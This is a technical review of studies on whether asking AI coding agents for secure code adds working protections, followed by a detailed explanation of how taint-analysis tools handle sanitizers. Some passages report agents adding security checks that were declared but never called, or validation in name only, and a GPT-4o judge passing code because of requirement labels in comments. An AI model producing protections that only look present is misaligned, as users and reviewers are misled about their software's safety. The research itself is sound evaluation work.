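By default, Flask keeps the session in a cookie in the visitor's browser, so a failure count stored in the session is lost when the cookie is discarded. The page locks out a person who mistypes a password five times, but not a guessing program that discards its cookies after each attempt. Counting failures per account in the application's database would enforce the limit on both. A reviewer working from a checklist might tick "account lockout" for either version.

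To test whether a request for secure code adds working protection or only the appearance of it, researchers would generate the same programs with and without the request, find the protective calls it added, and run the attacks those calls should stop. If the calls work, fewer attacks will succeed; otherwise, as many will succeed as before. The request could also add some calls that work and some that don't, so researchers would need to test each one. Scanner results aren't enough, because a scanner may accept a sanitizer by its name alone.

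### A fixed security paragraph in 400 applications

The largest controlled comparison, *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, relies on scanners. Darko Andročec of the University of Zagreb wrote 100 specifications for applications ranging from single-purpose utilities to platforms with several user roles. Claude Code and Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line agent, each built every application twice, once from the specification alone and once with the same security paragraph added. The paragraph named specific mechanisms, including parameterized queries, strong password hashing, secure session cookies and protection against forged requests, which another website sends through a logged-in visitor's browser.

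With the paragraph, scanner findings fell from about 20 per application to between 13 and 14. After adjustment for tool, complexity and language, the rate was 0.65 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.60 to 0.71), and the two tools responded about equally. The high-severity findings moved in two directions:

| High-severity findings | Without the paragraph | With the paragraph |
|---|---|---|
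| In the applications' own code | 103 | 54 |
| In outside packages | 198 | 344 |

The second row gives the number of advisories, public notices of known flaws in the packages an application installs. The number of packages applications declared directly also roughly doubled, from about three to more than six.

In the applications with the security paragraph, 220 of the 344 advisories came only through packages that the matching application without the paragraph did not include. All 220 traced back to three packages: the password-hashing library bcrypt, a session store and a database driver. The flaws were in the tools that build these packages, so the extra advisories do not mean that the added protections failed. For example, bcrypt can hash passwords correctly and still add warnings. Twelve applications used only alternatives that need no such tools, and none had a high-severity advisory.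 Andročec suggests naming the libraries in the prompt, though he found this pattern after the fact and did not test such an instruction.

The fall in findings is harder to interpret. Most of it was in findings about missing security headers, weak cookie settings and overly detailed error messages. Some of the protections against these problems almost always work if they are present. For example, once a server marks a cookie as off limits to scripts, the browser enforces the rule. But a sanitizer or permission check can be present and still not work. The scanners probed the running applications as well as reading their code, but nobody confirmed that any of the 6,721 findings was exploitable, or that a protection worked where the scanners found nothing.

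In *A.S.E 2.0*, Yu, Fan and colleagues (2026) used both static analysis and exploits to check nearly 29,000 working pieces of generated code for vulnerabilities. The two methods disagreed on 36.8% of them, and static analysis missed 40% of the code that the exploits broke.

The design also cannot isolate the effect of asking for security, because the security paragraph made the prompt longer and led the agents to build more. A paragraph of equal length on another subject would have helped separate these effects.

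An earlier pilot, *Vibe Coding and Web Application Security* (Andročec, 2026), comes closer to testing behaviour. Andročec had Claude Code build six applications, each with and without a security section, then reviewed the findings by hand and tried some of the attacks. He confirmed 51 flaws without the section and 24 with it, and all 13 flaws of critical or high severity were in the programs built without it. In one of those programs, he could forge login tokens because the signing secret was in the code. He reports that the matching versions built with the section eliminated or mitigated all 13 serious flaws. This supports the prediction that the protection would work, although each version was built only once and one person judged the results.

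### Login packages in applications without users

The 400 applications include 38 comparable pairs generated from 20 Node.js specifications that mentioned no users, accounts, roles or sessions. Of the 38 applications generated with the security paragraph, 36 declared a login or session package, compared with 17 of the 38 generated without it.

"Unneeded code" describes this better than "ineffective protection", because an application without users, like the unit converter, doesn't need a login. Even calling it an unneeded login goes beyond the data, since a program can declare a package without using it. Some of the session packages may be there because a common defence against forged requests keeps a secret token in the session. Agents also often add such packages unasked, as they did in the 17 cases without the paragraph.

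The result shows that agents add code for the security mechanisms a prompt names, whether or not the application needs them. A model that imitates the look of secure code would do this, but so would one that follows instructions literally, since the prompt called these requirements mandatory. The agents may still have implemented each mechanism properly. To check, someone would have to examine what the logins in these applications protect and try to bypass them.

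### Asking the model to check its own work

Singh, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Secure LLM Code*, varied how much help the prompt gave. Five assistants built the same small Flask application, with registration, login and a private dashboard, under four prompts:

- a plain request for the application
- the same request with the word "secure" added
- that request plus a long list of login guidelines drawn from a publication by NIST, the US standards agency
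- a follow-up that asked the assistant to sort the guidelines into completed, partly completed and incomplete, and then to fix the gaps

The researchers read the code and scored each security control as present, partial or absent. The word "secure" improved the scores only slightly and inconsistently. The list of guidelines improved them clearly, and the follow-up produced the highest scores. Account lockout, for instance, appeared in none of the five applications after the plain request, one after "secure", four after the guidelines and all five after the follow-up. Parameterized queries appeared in all 20 versions, including those from the plain request.

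These scores mostly measure whether controls were present in the code. Singh and colleagues also attacked the running applications by guessing passwords, replaying stolen session cookies and sending forged requests, but they say they did this to check whether missing controls were exploitable. Their results do not distinguish controls that withstood an attack from controls that were only present. A lockout that counts failures in the visitor's cookie could therefore have earned full marks. The forged-request test is also hard to interpret because it targeted a password-change page, which none of the prompts requested.

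They conclude that repeated prompting is strictly required for a comprehensive defence. Their evidence supports only the narrower claim that assistants include more controls when given a detailed list and a second chance to apply it. Code from Google Antigravity and one version of GitHub Copilot still had no protection against forged requests after the last prompt, and the guidelines in that prompt never mentioned that protection by name.

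### Requirements selected for each task

In *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*, Pedro Farinha tested a more tailored request. Software selected security requirements for each task from a knowledge base he had designed, and the model received them before writing code. He calls the requirements "governed" because each has a fixed identifier, a source and a version. Farinha used two benchmarks that judge security differently.

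On 59 Python tasks from DualGauge, the share of programs that passed every security test rose from 44.1% to 78.0% when the code was written with the requirements. DualGauge runs the code, but GPT-4o, a language model, decides whether each result is a pass. In 2 of the 371 security verdicts on code written with the requirements, GPT-4o cited a requirement number in a code comment as its reason for passing the program. Two cases can't explain the whole increase, but they show that such labels can influence GPT-4o's verdicts. GPT-4o was sometimes too lenient on code written without the requirements as well. It passed one program on a test for endless loops even though the test system had to stop the program after a minute. Farinha did not check the other passes for leniency.

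BaxBench gives firmer evidence because it runs exploits. This table shows the results for 28 programs per prompt, all written by Claude Opus 4.5:

| Prompt | Working | Working, and no exploit succeeded | Share of working programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No security reminder | 26 | 17 | 65% |
| Selected requirements | 21 | 18 | 86% |
| Reminder naming the tested weaknesses | 27 | 23 | 85% |

The share of working programs that withstood every exploit rose from 65% to 86%, mainly because five fewer programs worked. The number that withstood every exploit rose by only one. Six programs written with the security requirements failed functional tests that their counterparts had passed. Four of the six were stricter than the task required, including one that rejected the test's five-character password. A fairer comparison covers the 17 tasks on which the security tests ran to completion under both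 prompts. On four of these tasks, exploits broke only the program written without the requirements, and there were no tasks on which they broke only the program written with them. This suggests that the requirements made protection more effective, but with so few programs the difference could be chance (p = 0.125).

Farinha also searched for controls that BaxBench doesn't test and found much larger changes. Limits on the length of input fields appeared in none of the 28 programs without a reminder and in 25 with the requirements. Limits on the rate or size of requests went from 0 to 16, and login lockouts from 0 to 5. The study tested the programs' behaviour for a few weaknesses per task, but for the controls that increased most, it checked only whether they were present, not whether they worked.

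### Results from attack tests

Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, ran a simpler and much larger test. They gave coding agents 450 tasks based on 150 real vulnerabilities, first without mentioning security and then with one added sentence that asked for code free of plausible vulnerabilities. Hidden tests checked whether each program worked and attacked it while it ran. The table gives the share of tasks with a program that worked and withstood the attacks:

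| Model | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 24.7% | 46.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 21.3% | 38.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 22.0% | 37.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18.0% | 19.1% |

For three of the four models, a one-sentence reminder to write secure code made far more programs resist attack, and the share that passed the functional tests barely changed. Cosmetic changes alone could not produce this result. Most tasks still lacked a secure, working solution. The reminder did little for programs that revealed private information or let visitors make the server fetch forbidden addresses. To prevent these flaws, the agent has to work out which data and destinations are off limits, and a general request for security doesn't supply that information.

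Other attack tests found much smaller effects. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, a general security instruction raised the share of working, secure code from 12.6% to 13.9%, and slightly more of the code failed its functional tests. *Broken by Default* (2026), which used formal verification instead of attacks, found an average improvement of 4 percentage points from an explicit security prompt. The difference from Wu and colleagues' results may come from the models and the setting. Wu and colleagues' agents used their highest reasoning settings and could explore a project and run its code, whereas Yu and colleagues' models received a fixed selection of code and had to fill a gap in an existing file. Nobody has varied these factors separately.

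Wu and colleagues' experts examined 120 failed attempts and found security checks that GLM-5.3 had declared but never called, and what they describe as validation "in name only" from DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Those attempts came from the runs without the reminder to write secure code. The researchers did not report whether such useless checks became more or less common among the failures that remained after the reminder was added.

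The nearest evidence comes from another part of Yu and colleagues' study, where they changed the code and advice that models could see, rather than asking for secure code. When they selected this material for security, working but exploitable code fell only slightly, from 44.9 to 42.6 per 100 attempts. Within that total, cases where the model called a suitable safeguard but an exploit still succeeded rose from 4.0 to 9.4. Part of this rise is expected, because a model that sees more safeguards has more chances to misuse one. The figures come from automatic labels, which agreed well but not perfectly with manual ones.

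Yu and colleagues asked models to write a page for OpenEMR, a medical records program, that should let only certain staff amend a patient's record. When the models were given general security advice, some versions checked only that the user was logged in, which didn't stop the attacker, who was logged in too. When the models were given the project's permission rule, 12 of 18 versions were secure, but four others checked the permission only after the program had processed the change.

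Asking for security can therefore produce working protection, and with some current models it often does. The studies do not show how many useless checks the models add along with it. Wu and colleagues could find out from the programs they already have. They could look for protective calls in the programs that still failed after the reminder and test each call against the attack that succeeded.

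## How taint tracking treats a sanitizer

Several of the studies above counted vulnerabilities with static analysis, which for injection flaws usually means taint tracking. A taint tracker's rules specify how to treat data that has passed through a sanitizer, but they don't test whether the sanitizer works, so the tracker can analyze an entire program and still miss a sanitizer that does nothing.

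### The rules

The analysis keeps a set of the variables that may hold untrusted data and updates it statement by statement. Su, Navas and Gurfinkel (2026), in *Taint Analysis via Heap-Aware Propagation*, write the rules out for a small language based on C. This is a simplified version, in which T is the set of tainted variables:

| Statement | What happens to T | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `x = input()` | T becomes T ∪ {x} | Data from a source is tainted |
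| `x = e` | T becomes T ∪ {x} if `e` uses a variable in T, and T − {x} otherwise | A value computed from tainted data is tainted |
| `x = s(y)` | T becomes T − {x} | A recognized sanitizer returns clean data |
| `output(x)` | No change, but the tool reports an alert if x ∈ T | Tainted data has reached a sink |

Here `x` and `y` are variables, `e` is any expression, and `s` is a function that the tool recognizes as a sanitizer. T ∪ {x} is the set T with x added, T − {x} is T with x removed, and x ∈ T means x is in T. For example, after the statements `x = input()`, `y = x + 1` and `z = 3`, T contains x and y but not z.

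When two branches meet, the analysis keeps every variable that is tainted on either one, so a sanitizer that runs on only one branch doesn't remove the alert. For a loop, the analysis repeats the rules until T, the set of tainted variables, stops changing.

### A function called `clean`

In this four-line program, `request.args` holds text from the web address, so it is a source, and `send_page` is a sink:

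```python
def clean(text): return text
name = request.args["name"]
safe = clean(name)
send_page("<p>" + safe + "</p>")
```

`clean` returns its input, so it is ineffective against cross-site scripting. Whether a taint tracker reports the flaw depends on how the tool handles the call on line 3:

| Line | T if the tool follows the body of `clean` | T if someone has declared `clean` a barrier |
|---|---|---|
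| 2 | {name} | {name} |
| 3 | {name, text, safe} | {name} |
| 4 | `safe` is in T, so the tool reports an alert | `safe` is not in T, so the tool reports nothing |

When the tool follows the function body, `text` takes its value from `name` and becomes tainted, and `safe` takes its value from `text`. When `clean` is a barrier, the tool applies the sanitizer rule instead, regardless of what the function contains, but the attack works in both cases.

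The alert in the middle column says less about `clean` than it seems to. Suppose the function did its job:

```python
def clean(text): return "".join(c for c in text if c.isalnum())
```

This version keeps only letters and digits, which can't form markup. But its result is still computed from tainted text, so a tool that traces data through the function's body reports the same alert as before. The alert means that untrusted data reached the page through a function the tool doesn't recognize. Someone has to read the function to find out whether it works.

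A taint tracker does much better when the sanitizer is sound and the program ignores what it returns:

```python
comment = request.form["comment"]
sanitize_html(comment)
send_page("<p>" + comment + "</p>")
```

If `sanitize_html` works and the tool recognizes it, the cleaned copy is free of taint. But the program never stores that copy, so `comment` stays in T and reaches the sink. The tool then reports an alert without needing any information about how the sanitizer works.

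That result depends on the rule describing the sanitizer correctly. In Su and colleagues' version, `sanitize(x)` removes the taint from the variable passed to it, which suits C functions that change data in place. The same rule would hide the mistake if it were applied to a Python function that returns a copy.

Whoever writes a Semgrep rule decides whether a check marks its input as clean. Semgrep's *Advanced taint analysis techniques* gives an example with `check_if_safe(x)` on a line by itself, followed by a sink that uses `x`. By default, Semgrep still reports the sink. If the rule turns on the `by-side-effect` option, Semgrep treats `x` as clean from the check onward. This is right for a check that stops the program when the data is bad, but wrong for one that returns true or false and relies on the program to act on the result.

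### Barriers, guards and summaries

"Barrier" is the general term for a point where tracking stops. CodeQL represents a program as a graph of places that data can move between, and a barrier removes a place from that graph completely, according to GitHub's *Module CodeInjectionConfig*.

A validator needs different treatment, because it returns an answer and leaves the data as it was. CodeQL models it as a *barrier guard*, which stops tracking only on one branch of a condition. The example in GitHub's *Member predicate TaintTracking::Configuration::isSanitizerGuard* is a comparison with a constant:

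```javascript
if (x == "some-constant") { use(x); }
```

Inside the braces, `x` can only be the constant, so an attacker no longer controls it, but it remains tainted outside them. A program that calls a validator and ignores the result has no such branch, so the taint reaches the sink and the tool reports it. The tool also catches a reversed check, because the guard clears the data only on the branch where the validator accepted it. But it misses a validator that always returns true, for the same reason it misses `clean`.

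Programs also call functions whose code the analyzer doesn't read, such as those in the standard library and outside packages. The analyzer handles these calls with *summaries*, which are handwritten descriptions of how taint passes through a call. GitHub's *Customizing Library Models for JavaScript* gives the example of `decodeURIComponent`, which decodes text from a web address. Under its summary, the returned value is tainted if the first argument is.

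In *Preserve the Vulnerability, Break the Alert*, Cao, Ding and Xu (2026) use the term *modeling boundary* for the limit of what the rules and summaries cover. When data crosses this boundary, the analyzer loses track of it, but the data still reaches the sink when the program runs. In CodeQL, a library call with no summary passes no taint on. A summary can also leave out some of a function's outputs. Cao and colleagues found that an ordinary-looking change to a program can make an alert disappear while the vulnerability remains, so the disappearance of an alert is weak evidence that the vulnerability was fixed.

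If a `sanitize` function comes from an outside package and has no summary, CodeQL treats its result as clean, as if somebody had declared the function a barrier.

Summaries also can't mark data as tainted again after a sanitizer has cleaned it. Suppose a program escapes a comment and then decodes it, which can restore the characters that the escaping replaced. The tool records only whether each variable is tainted, not whether later code undid the cleaning. It treats the escaped comment as clean under the sanitizer rule, so it treats the decoder's output as clean too and reports nothing.

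### How CodeQL and Semgrep recognize a sanitizer

Until this year, adding a barrier to CodeQL meant writing custom query code. Since version 2.25.2, which GitHub announced in April 2026, a developer can instead add a row to a settings file. This row, from GitHub's *Customizing library models for C and C++*, declares a function that escapes text for a MySQL database:

```yaml
- ["", "", False, "mysql_real_escape_string", "", "", "Argument[*1]", "sql-injection", "manual"]
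```

The fourth value is the function's name. `Argument[*1]` identifies where the cleaned text ends up, here the memory that the second argument points to. `sql-injection` is the barrier's *kind*, which determines which queries take it into account (a CodeQL query is a search for one type of flaw). The last value records where the row came from. A row for a guard has one more value, the result that the validator must return for the data to count as safe. Neither type of row describes what the function does to the data, so a row for `clean` would look just as valid.

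Because each barrier has a kind, CodeQL can catch some sanitizers used in the wrong place. If someone has declared an HTML escaper only for cross-site scripting, it has no effect on the SQL injection query, so a program that relies on it to protect a database query still produces an alert.

Kinds are too broad for the analysis to catch every such mistake, though. In GitHub's example, the escaped name goes between quotation marks in the SQL command, and the escaping prevents an attacker from closing them. If the programmer had put the value where a number belongs, without quotation marks, the escaping would give little protection because the attacker wouldn't need to close any. The barrier has the kind `sql-injection` in both programs, so it would stop the taint in both.

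In Semgrep, each rule lists its own sanitizers, so a rule for cross-site scripting can have different ones from a rule for SQL injection. This has much the same effect as CodeQL's kinds. The documentation gives the example pattern `sanitize(...)`, where the dots stand for any arguments. By default, Semgrep treats everything inside a matching call as sanitized, unless the rule's author sets the `exact` option.

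Both tools therefore use names to find functions that a person has listed. CodeQL also has at least one rule based on a more worrying practice, inferring what a function does from its name. The rule concerns regular expressions, which are patterns for searching text. If a visitor's text becomes part of a pattern, it can change what the pattern matches, so a program should escape it first. GitHub's *Module RegExpInjection* treats any call to a function "whose name suggests that it escapes regular expression meta-characters" as a sanitizer. Under this rule, a stub with a suitable name stops the taint even if nobody has declared it a sanitizer.

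Other built-in rules recognize sanitizers by the form of the code. For cross-site scripting in Go, GitHub's *Class SharedXss::MetacharEscapeSanitizer* covers calls to escape functions and replacements that involve a character with special meaning in HTML. According to the same page, these queries "do not attempt to reason about correctness or completeness of sanitizers". The JavaScript version, GitHub's *Class Shared::MetacharEscapeSanitizer*, requires a replacement that covers every match, which excludes filters that change only the first one. But it accepts a replacement that involves any one of several characters, and which of them matter depends on where the program uses the text.

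Some guards apply to every type of flaw. Those listed in *Module TaintTracking*, the documentation for the CodeQL add-on library qtil, include tests for whether a value is in a list of allowed values and conditions that check tainted text against a regular expression. Checking against a list is a strong defence if the list is right, because the program accepts nothing else. A regular expression can be strict or can accept almost anything, and the documentation doesn't specify what it must exclude, although the underlying code may be more selective.

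### Queries for faulty sanitizers

CodeQL also has queries that look for known mistakes in sanitizers. The one described in GitHub's *Incomplete string escaping or encoding* matches two of them in JavaScript. The first is the one in the script-tag filter described earlier, where the code replaces only the first occurrence:

```javascript
function escapeQuotes(s) { return s.replace("'", "''"); }
```

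This function is supposed to double each single quote so that a database reads it as ordinary text. In the other mistake, the code puts a backslash before special characters but not before backslashes already in the text. An attacker's backslash can then cancel the one the code adds.

This query examines the replacement itself rather than tracing data from a source to a sink, so it can report a broken escaping function even if no untrusted data reaches it. GitHub accepts this because incomplete escaping can also garble ordinary text. It first recommends using a well-tested library, and describes prepared statements (parameterized queries) as safer still.

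Three other queries deal with sanitizers that suit one purpose and fail at another, or with checks that accept too much:

- GitHub's *Incomplete HTML attribute sanitization* describes a search for text that has lost its angle brackets but can still do harm inside an HTML attribute. The ordinary cross-site scripting query could accept the same replacement as a sanitizer.
- GitHub's *Improper code sanitization* deals with programs that build JavaScript code out of text and protect it with an HTML sanitizer or with `JSON.stringify`, a function that writes data in a standard format. Neither is sufficient for that purpose.
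- GitHub's *Incomplete regular expression for hostnames* covers checks that a web address belongs to an approved site. An unescaped dot in a regular expression matches any character, so a pattern written for one site can also match another site's name.

The taint-tracking query for generated JavaScript treats the call to the HTML sanitizer as the *source*, as GitHub's *Module ImproperCodeSanitization* shows. It follows the sanitizer's output and reports an alert if that output ends up in code. An ordinary query stops following data once it reaches a sanitizer.

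None of these queries would match `clean`, because they detect particular mistakes in attempts to write a sanitizer, and `clean` replaces nothing and calls no sanitizer.

The rules give the following results for the forms of failed sanitization described earlier:

| Fault | Result of ordinary taint tracking |
|---|---|
| A stub that returns its input, in code the tool reads | Alert, unless a rule or a declaration makes it a barrier |
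| A sound sanitizer whose result the program discards | Alert, unless the rule clears the argument itself |
| A validator whose answer the program ignores | Alert, with the same exception |
| An HTML sanitizer used for a database query | Alert, if the tool keeps separate sanitizers for each type of flaw |
| A sanitizer for the right language but the wrong position, such as an attribute | Usually nothing, without a special query |
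| A sanitizer whose work a later decoding step undoes | Nothing |
| A recognized sanitizer with a mistake inside it | Nothing, without a special query |

The tool does well when the fault lies in how the program uses a sanitizer and badly when it lies in the sanitizer itself.

### False alarms and misses

A tool could avoid missing flaws because of `clean` if it treated no custom function as a sanitizer. But if a program passed visitors' text through a working custom function in 40 places, the tool would report 40 false alerts, and its users might soon stop reading them. Listing the function as a sanitizer in a settings file takes one row and removes all 40 alerts, but if the function is a stub, the alerts it removes are correct.

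The Clang Static Analyzer, a tool for C and C++, recognizes no sanitizers by default, so users have to list their own in its configuration, as LLVM's *Taint Analysis Configuration* explains. CodeQL, by contrast, comes with many built in.

Tools also differ in what they assume about functions they can't read:

| Tool | Result of calling a function it does not read |
|---|---|
| Checker Framework's tainting checker | Tainted |
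| Semgrep, when taint tracking was new in 2021 | Tainted if an argument is tainted |
| TaintTyper | Tainted if an argument is tainted |
| CodeQL, for a library function with no summary | Clean |

TaintTyper is a research tool built on the Checker Framework, which adds extra checks to Java. In *Practical Type-Based Taint Checking and Inference (Extended Version)*, Karimipour, Das and colleagues (2025) explain that they designed it partly because the older assumption produced too many false alarms to be usable. When they ran TaintTyper on seven open-source Java projects, the number of reported errors rose from 100 to 370 if they turned off its alternative to that assumption and several smaller improvements. Semgrep's milder assumption may also produce too many false alarms in some programs, according to Semgrep's *Taint mode is now in beta*, which offers sanitizer patterns as the remedy.

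CodeQL, at the other end of the table, assumes that a library function without a summary does not pass tainted data on. This avoids these alarms, but CodeQL misses flaws whenever such a function does pass tainted data on.

Declaring a barrier is thus an ordinary part of using a taint tracker, and people often have good reasons to do it. But the declaration identifies a function by name, so it stays in force even if someone later rewrites the function and breaks it. If an agent's repair weakened the code inside a declared sanitizer, for example, a new scan would give the same clean result as the last one. Someone would have to test or analyze the sanitizer itself to catch the change.

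### Type-based checking and better tracking of memory

Two recent improvements make taint tracking faster or more precise. Each still relies on a list of sanitizers.

TaintTyper builds the analysis into Java's types, which specify whether a variable holds a number, text or something else. It adds the labels `@Tainted` and `@Untainted`. Untainted data may go anywhere, but tainted data may not go where the program requires untainted data. A third label, `@PolyTaint`, marks functions whose result is tainted only if their input is. These labels let the checker examine each function separately instead of tracing data through the whole program. TaintTyper infers most of the labels automatically. This took between 8 minutes and almost 6 hours per project and needs to run only once.

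Across the seven projects, Karimipour and colleagues counted 93 real flows of tainted data to a sink. TaintTyper found all of them, while CodeQL found about half, ranging from 11% to 89% per project. TaintTyper's checks ran 2.93 to 22.9 times faster. Its share of correct reports was lower than CodeQL's on three projects and equal or higher on the other four.

Nobody knows every flaw in these projects, so the researchers pooled the correct reports from TaintTyper, CodeQL and a third tool and measured each tool against the pool. TaintTyper's score of 100% means only that the other two found nothing it had missed. The researchers counted a report as correct if the flow looked feasible when they read the code, and did not test it by attacking the programs. They used CodeQL 2.15.1, which is now old.

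Types do offer one advantage over a plain barrier. Suppose a programmer labels the result of `clean` as untainted:

```java
@Untainted String clean(@Tainted String text) { return text; }
```

The type system treats this line as an error because the function is declared to return untainted data but returns tainted data. A barrier declaration for the same function would produce no error. But a version that removed all the dangerous characters would also fail the check, since its result would still come from tainted text. The programmer would have to suppress the warning, and the checker would then accept the label no matter what the function did. Karimipour and colleagues assume that someone else supplies the rules for sanitizers, and their prototype includes a few well-known ones.

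Su and colleagues work on C programs, where memory is hard to track. A C program often stores several values together in one block, such as an ID number next to text that a visitor sent. If the program reads the text at a position they can't predict, some analyzers stop distinguishing the parts of the block. The visitor's text then makes the ID look tainted, and printing the ID causes a false alarm. Su and colleagues record the range of positions that each access might touch and merge only the parts that overlap.

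On 197 C programs, this reduced warnings from 457 to 439 (3.9%) and increased running time by 0.8%. All 18 removed warnings involved one of two patterns in how programs lay out or address memory. The reduction was small because few sinks in these programs depended on those patterns.

How precisely an analyzer models memory also affects how it treats working sanitizers. If one entry in its model stands for several objects, cleaning one of them doesn't make the others safe. Su and colleagues' tool therefore clears an entry only when it represents a single object. Otherwise the entry stays tainted, which can cause a false alarm after a sound sanitizer. The tool reads a list of sanitizers from its configuration and treats the specified arguments as clean after each call.

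Two tools can disagree even with the same list. Su and colleagues gave their tool and another taint analyzer, PhASAR, almost identical lists of sources, sinks and sanitizers. On the 155 programs that both could finish, the tools gave different answers at 92 sinks, mainly because they propagate taint and represent memory differently. A clean result from one taint tracker therefore depends on that tool's model as well as on the program.

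### Why permission checks are a poor fit

Taint tracking suits encryption reasonably well, with a secret as the source and a place where outsiders might read it as the sink. CodeQL has a query of this type for sensitive data that a program sends over a network unencrypted. The tool has to treat encryption as a barrier, or it would report every properly encrypted message. For the `encrypt` function that only produces base64, the result again depends on whether the tool follows the data through the function or treats it as encryption.

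Permission checks are harder because they don't change data:

```python
invoice = load_invoice(request.args["id"])
if may_view(user, invoice):
    show(invoice)
```

If `load_invoice` uses a parameterized query, the visitor's text can't alter the database command, so a taint tracker looking for SQL injection correctly finds nothing. It would also find nothing if someone deleted the call to `may_view`, because the same invoice would reach `show` by the same route. The check only controls whether the last line runs.

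Researchers call this a *control dependency*, as opposed to a data dependency, in which one value is computed from another. Su and colleagues track only data dependencies and leave control dependencies to future work. Karimipour and colleagues make the same choice, which they describe as normal for practical taint analysis.

A developer could adapt the method by declaring invoices as the source, the page as the sink and `may_view` as a guard. The tool would then report any page that displays an invoice without calling `may_view`. Someone would have to specify which data is confidential, because the code seldom does. The tool would still accept a `may_view` that returns true whenever the permissions server is down, because it treats a true result as sufficient regardless of how the function produced it.

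Taint tracking is even less able to detect the flaw in the sign-in route that never compares the password. The password enters the program as tainted data but never reaches a sink. The flaw is that the program doesn't use the password to decide whether to start a session, and none of the four rules covers decisions.

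## Methods that test whether a protection works

A taint tracker that follows the code reports the same alert for the version of `clean` that returns its input and the version that keeps only letters and digits. To tell them apart, an analysis must determine whether the function can still return a harmful value.

Let S be the sanitizer, treated as a function from strings to strings, and let Σ* be the set of all strings. S(Σ*) is then the set of everything the sanitizer can return. If B is the set of strings that are dangerous at the sink, the sanitizer works when

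S(Σ*) ∩ B = ∅

which means that no possible output is dangerous. Suppose B contains every string with a `<` in it, a rough description of what an attacker needs to add markup to a page:

| Version of `clean` | S(Σ*) | Overlap with B | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns its input | All strings | Every string with a `<` | Ineffective |
| Keeps letters and digits | Strings of letters and digits | Empty | Works |

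These sets are infinite, so no tool can check every string in them. But a *finite automaton*, a diagram of states with arrows that stand for characters, can describe many infinite sets exactly. Standard algorithms can intersect two automata and check whether any string is in both sets.

### String analysis: Saner and BEK

In *Saner*, Balzarotti, Cova and colleagues (2008) applied this idea to websites written in PHP. Their tool starts with ordinary taint tracking, then builds an automaton for each sink that describes every string that could reach it. The tool models common string functions exactly, including replacements, and assumes that a loop or an unmodeled function could produce any string. It then intersects this automaton with one that describes the dangerous strings. If the intersection is empty, the sanitizer is safe by that description.

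Assuming that any output is possible causes false alarms, so a second stage tries to confirm each warning. It extracts the string operations between source and sink, runs them on a large set of attack strings and checks whether any attack survives. If one does, the developer gets a concrete input that defeats the sanitizer. If none does, the set may still be missing an attack that would work. Balzarotti and colleagues therefore let developers either drop the unconfirmed warnings or review them by hand.

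Saner found previously unknown flaws in real applications. Balzarotti and colleagues suggest that such flaws last because earlier tools reported an error at every custom sanitizer, so programmers expected the warning and saw little need to check the function again.

The result depends heavily on B. Saner's simplest description of cross-site scripting, shown in the table, is any string with a `<`. The earlier image caption code, which replaces angle brackets but not quotation marks, would pass that test even though an attacker can break out of the attribute. Balzarotti and colleagues acknowledge this kind of attack and note that a more detailed automaton could cover it.

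Hooimeijer, Livshits and colleagues (2011), in *Fast and Precise Sanitizer Analysis with BEK*, studied only the sanitizer. Developers write it in a small language, BEK, whose programs read a string one character at a time and can store a few yes-or-no facts. The system converts the program into a *transducer*, an automaton that writes output as it reads input. A transducer for basic HTML escaping needs only one state. It writes `&lt;` when it reads `<`, escapes the other special characters similarly and copies everything else.

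Because the language is so restricted, the transducer matches the program exactly, without Saner's approximations. Its arrows carry conditions such as "any letter" instead of single characters, which keeps it small despite the size of Unicode. The system can then settle several questions about a sanitizer S or a pair of sanitizers S and T:

| Question | In notation | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Can a known attack string b come out? | Is there an x with S(x) = b? | If so, the system produces such an x |
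| Does a second pass change anything? | Is S(S(x)) = S(x) for every x? | Large applications sometimes sanitize the same text twice |
| Does the order matter? | Is S(T(x)) = T(S(x)) for every x? | Some pairs stop an attack in one order only |
| Do two versions agree? | Is S(x) = T(x) for every x? | Libraries often have their own version of the same function |

Checking HTML encoders against a public list of attack strings took between 36 and 39 seconds. BEK took under a second to show that one of two Microsoft functions for encoding HTML escapes single quotes and the other does not. This difference matters for any attribute in single quotes. About 79% of the sanitizers that Hooimeijer and colleagues tested gave the same result whether applied once or twice, but only 28.6% commuted, meaning that the order in which they were applied made no difference. The researchers also hired freelancers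 to write an HTML encoder, and most of the versions disagreed on at least some inputs. A disagreement is not necessarily a flaw, since two safe encoders can represent the same character differently.

BEK's main drawback is that someone has to write the sanitizer in its language or translate it. Later work took other approaches. *Path- and index-sensitive string analysis based on monadic second-order logic* presents PISA, a purely static analysis. Its creators say it is precise enough to do without Saner's second stage, so developers can use it before a program is ready to run. *Using Unit Testing to Detect Sanitization Flaws* instead extracts the sanitizers from a program, runs them on automatically generated attacks and finds flaws that static analysis misses. The study of popular websites by Klein and colleagues combined static analysis with execution.

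### DjangoChecker: matching the sanitizer to its destination

The right sanitizer depends on where in the page a value ends up. Steinhauser and Tůma built DjangoChecker, which runs the application to check whether it uses the right one. They assume that Django's sanitizers are sound, and the tool does not examine their code.

Where an ordinary taint tracker would stop at the first sanitizer, DjangoChecker continues and adds the name of each sanitizer to the value's history. When the value reaches the page, the tool puts a random marker next to it, parses the finished page much as a browser would, and uses the marker to find the value's context, such as a web address or a JavaScript string. A handwritten list gives the contexts that each sanitizer can handle. For a value that has passed through a single sanitizer s and landed in context C, the test is whether

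C ∈ M(s)

where M(s) is the set of contexts that s handles. HTML escaping has ordinary text and quoted attributes in its set, but not web addresses. If several sanitizers have acted on the value, the tool checks the whole sequence against the nested contexts that the browser will decode.

Steinhauser and Tůma ran DjangoChecker on eight mature, human-written open-source applications totaling over half a million lines of code. It recorded 661 distinct combinations of source, sanitizers and sink, of which 85 (13%) were incorrect. The researchers confirmed all 85 by hand. The share of incorrect combinations ranged from 0% in Shuup to 21% in Opps, and Netbox accounted for 44 of the 85.

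Only seven of the 85 combinations had no sanitizer. The other 78 used HTML escaping where it was unsuitable, and in 68 of those the value went into a web address. Many of these mistakes are harmless in practice, for example when an attacker can alter only a part of the address that visitors could change anyway. The researchers ran their own JavaScript through 26 of the 85. Since only seven had no sanitizer, at least 19 of those 26 had one that failed to stop the attack, which makes them ineffective protections in the strict sense.

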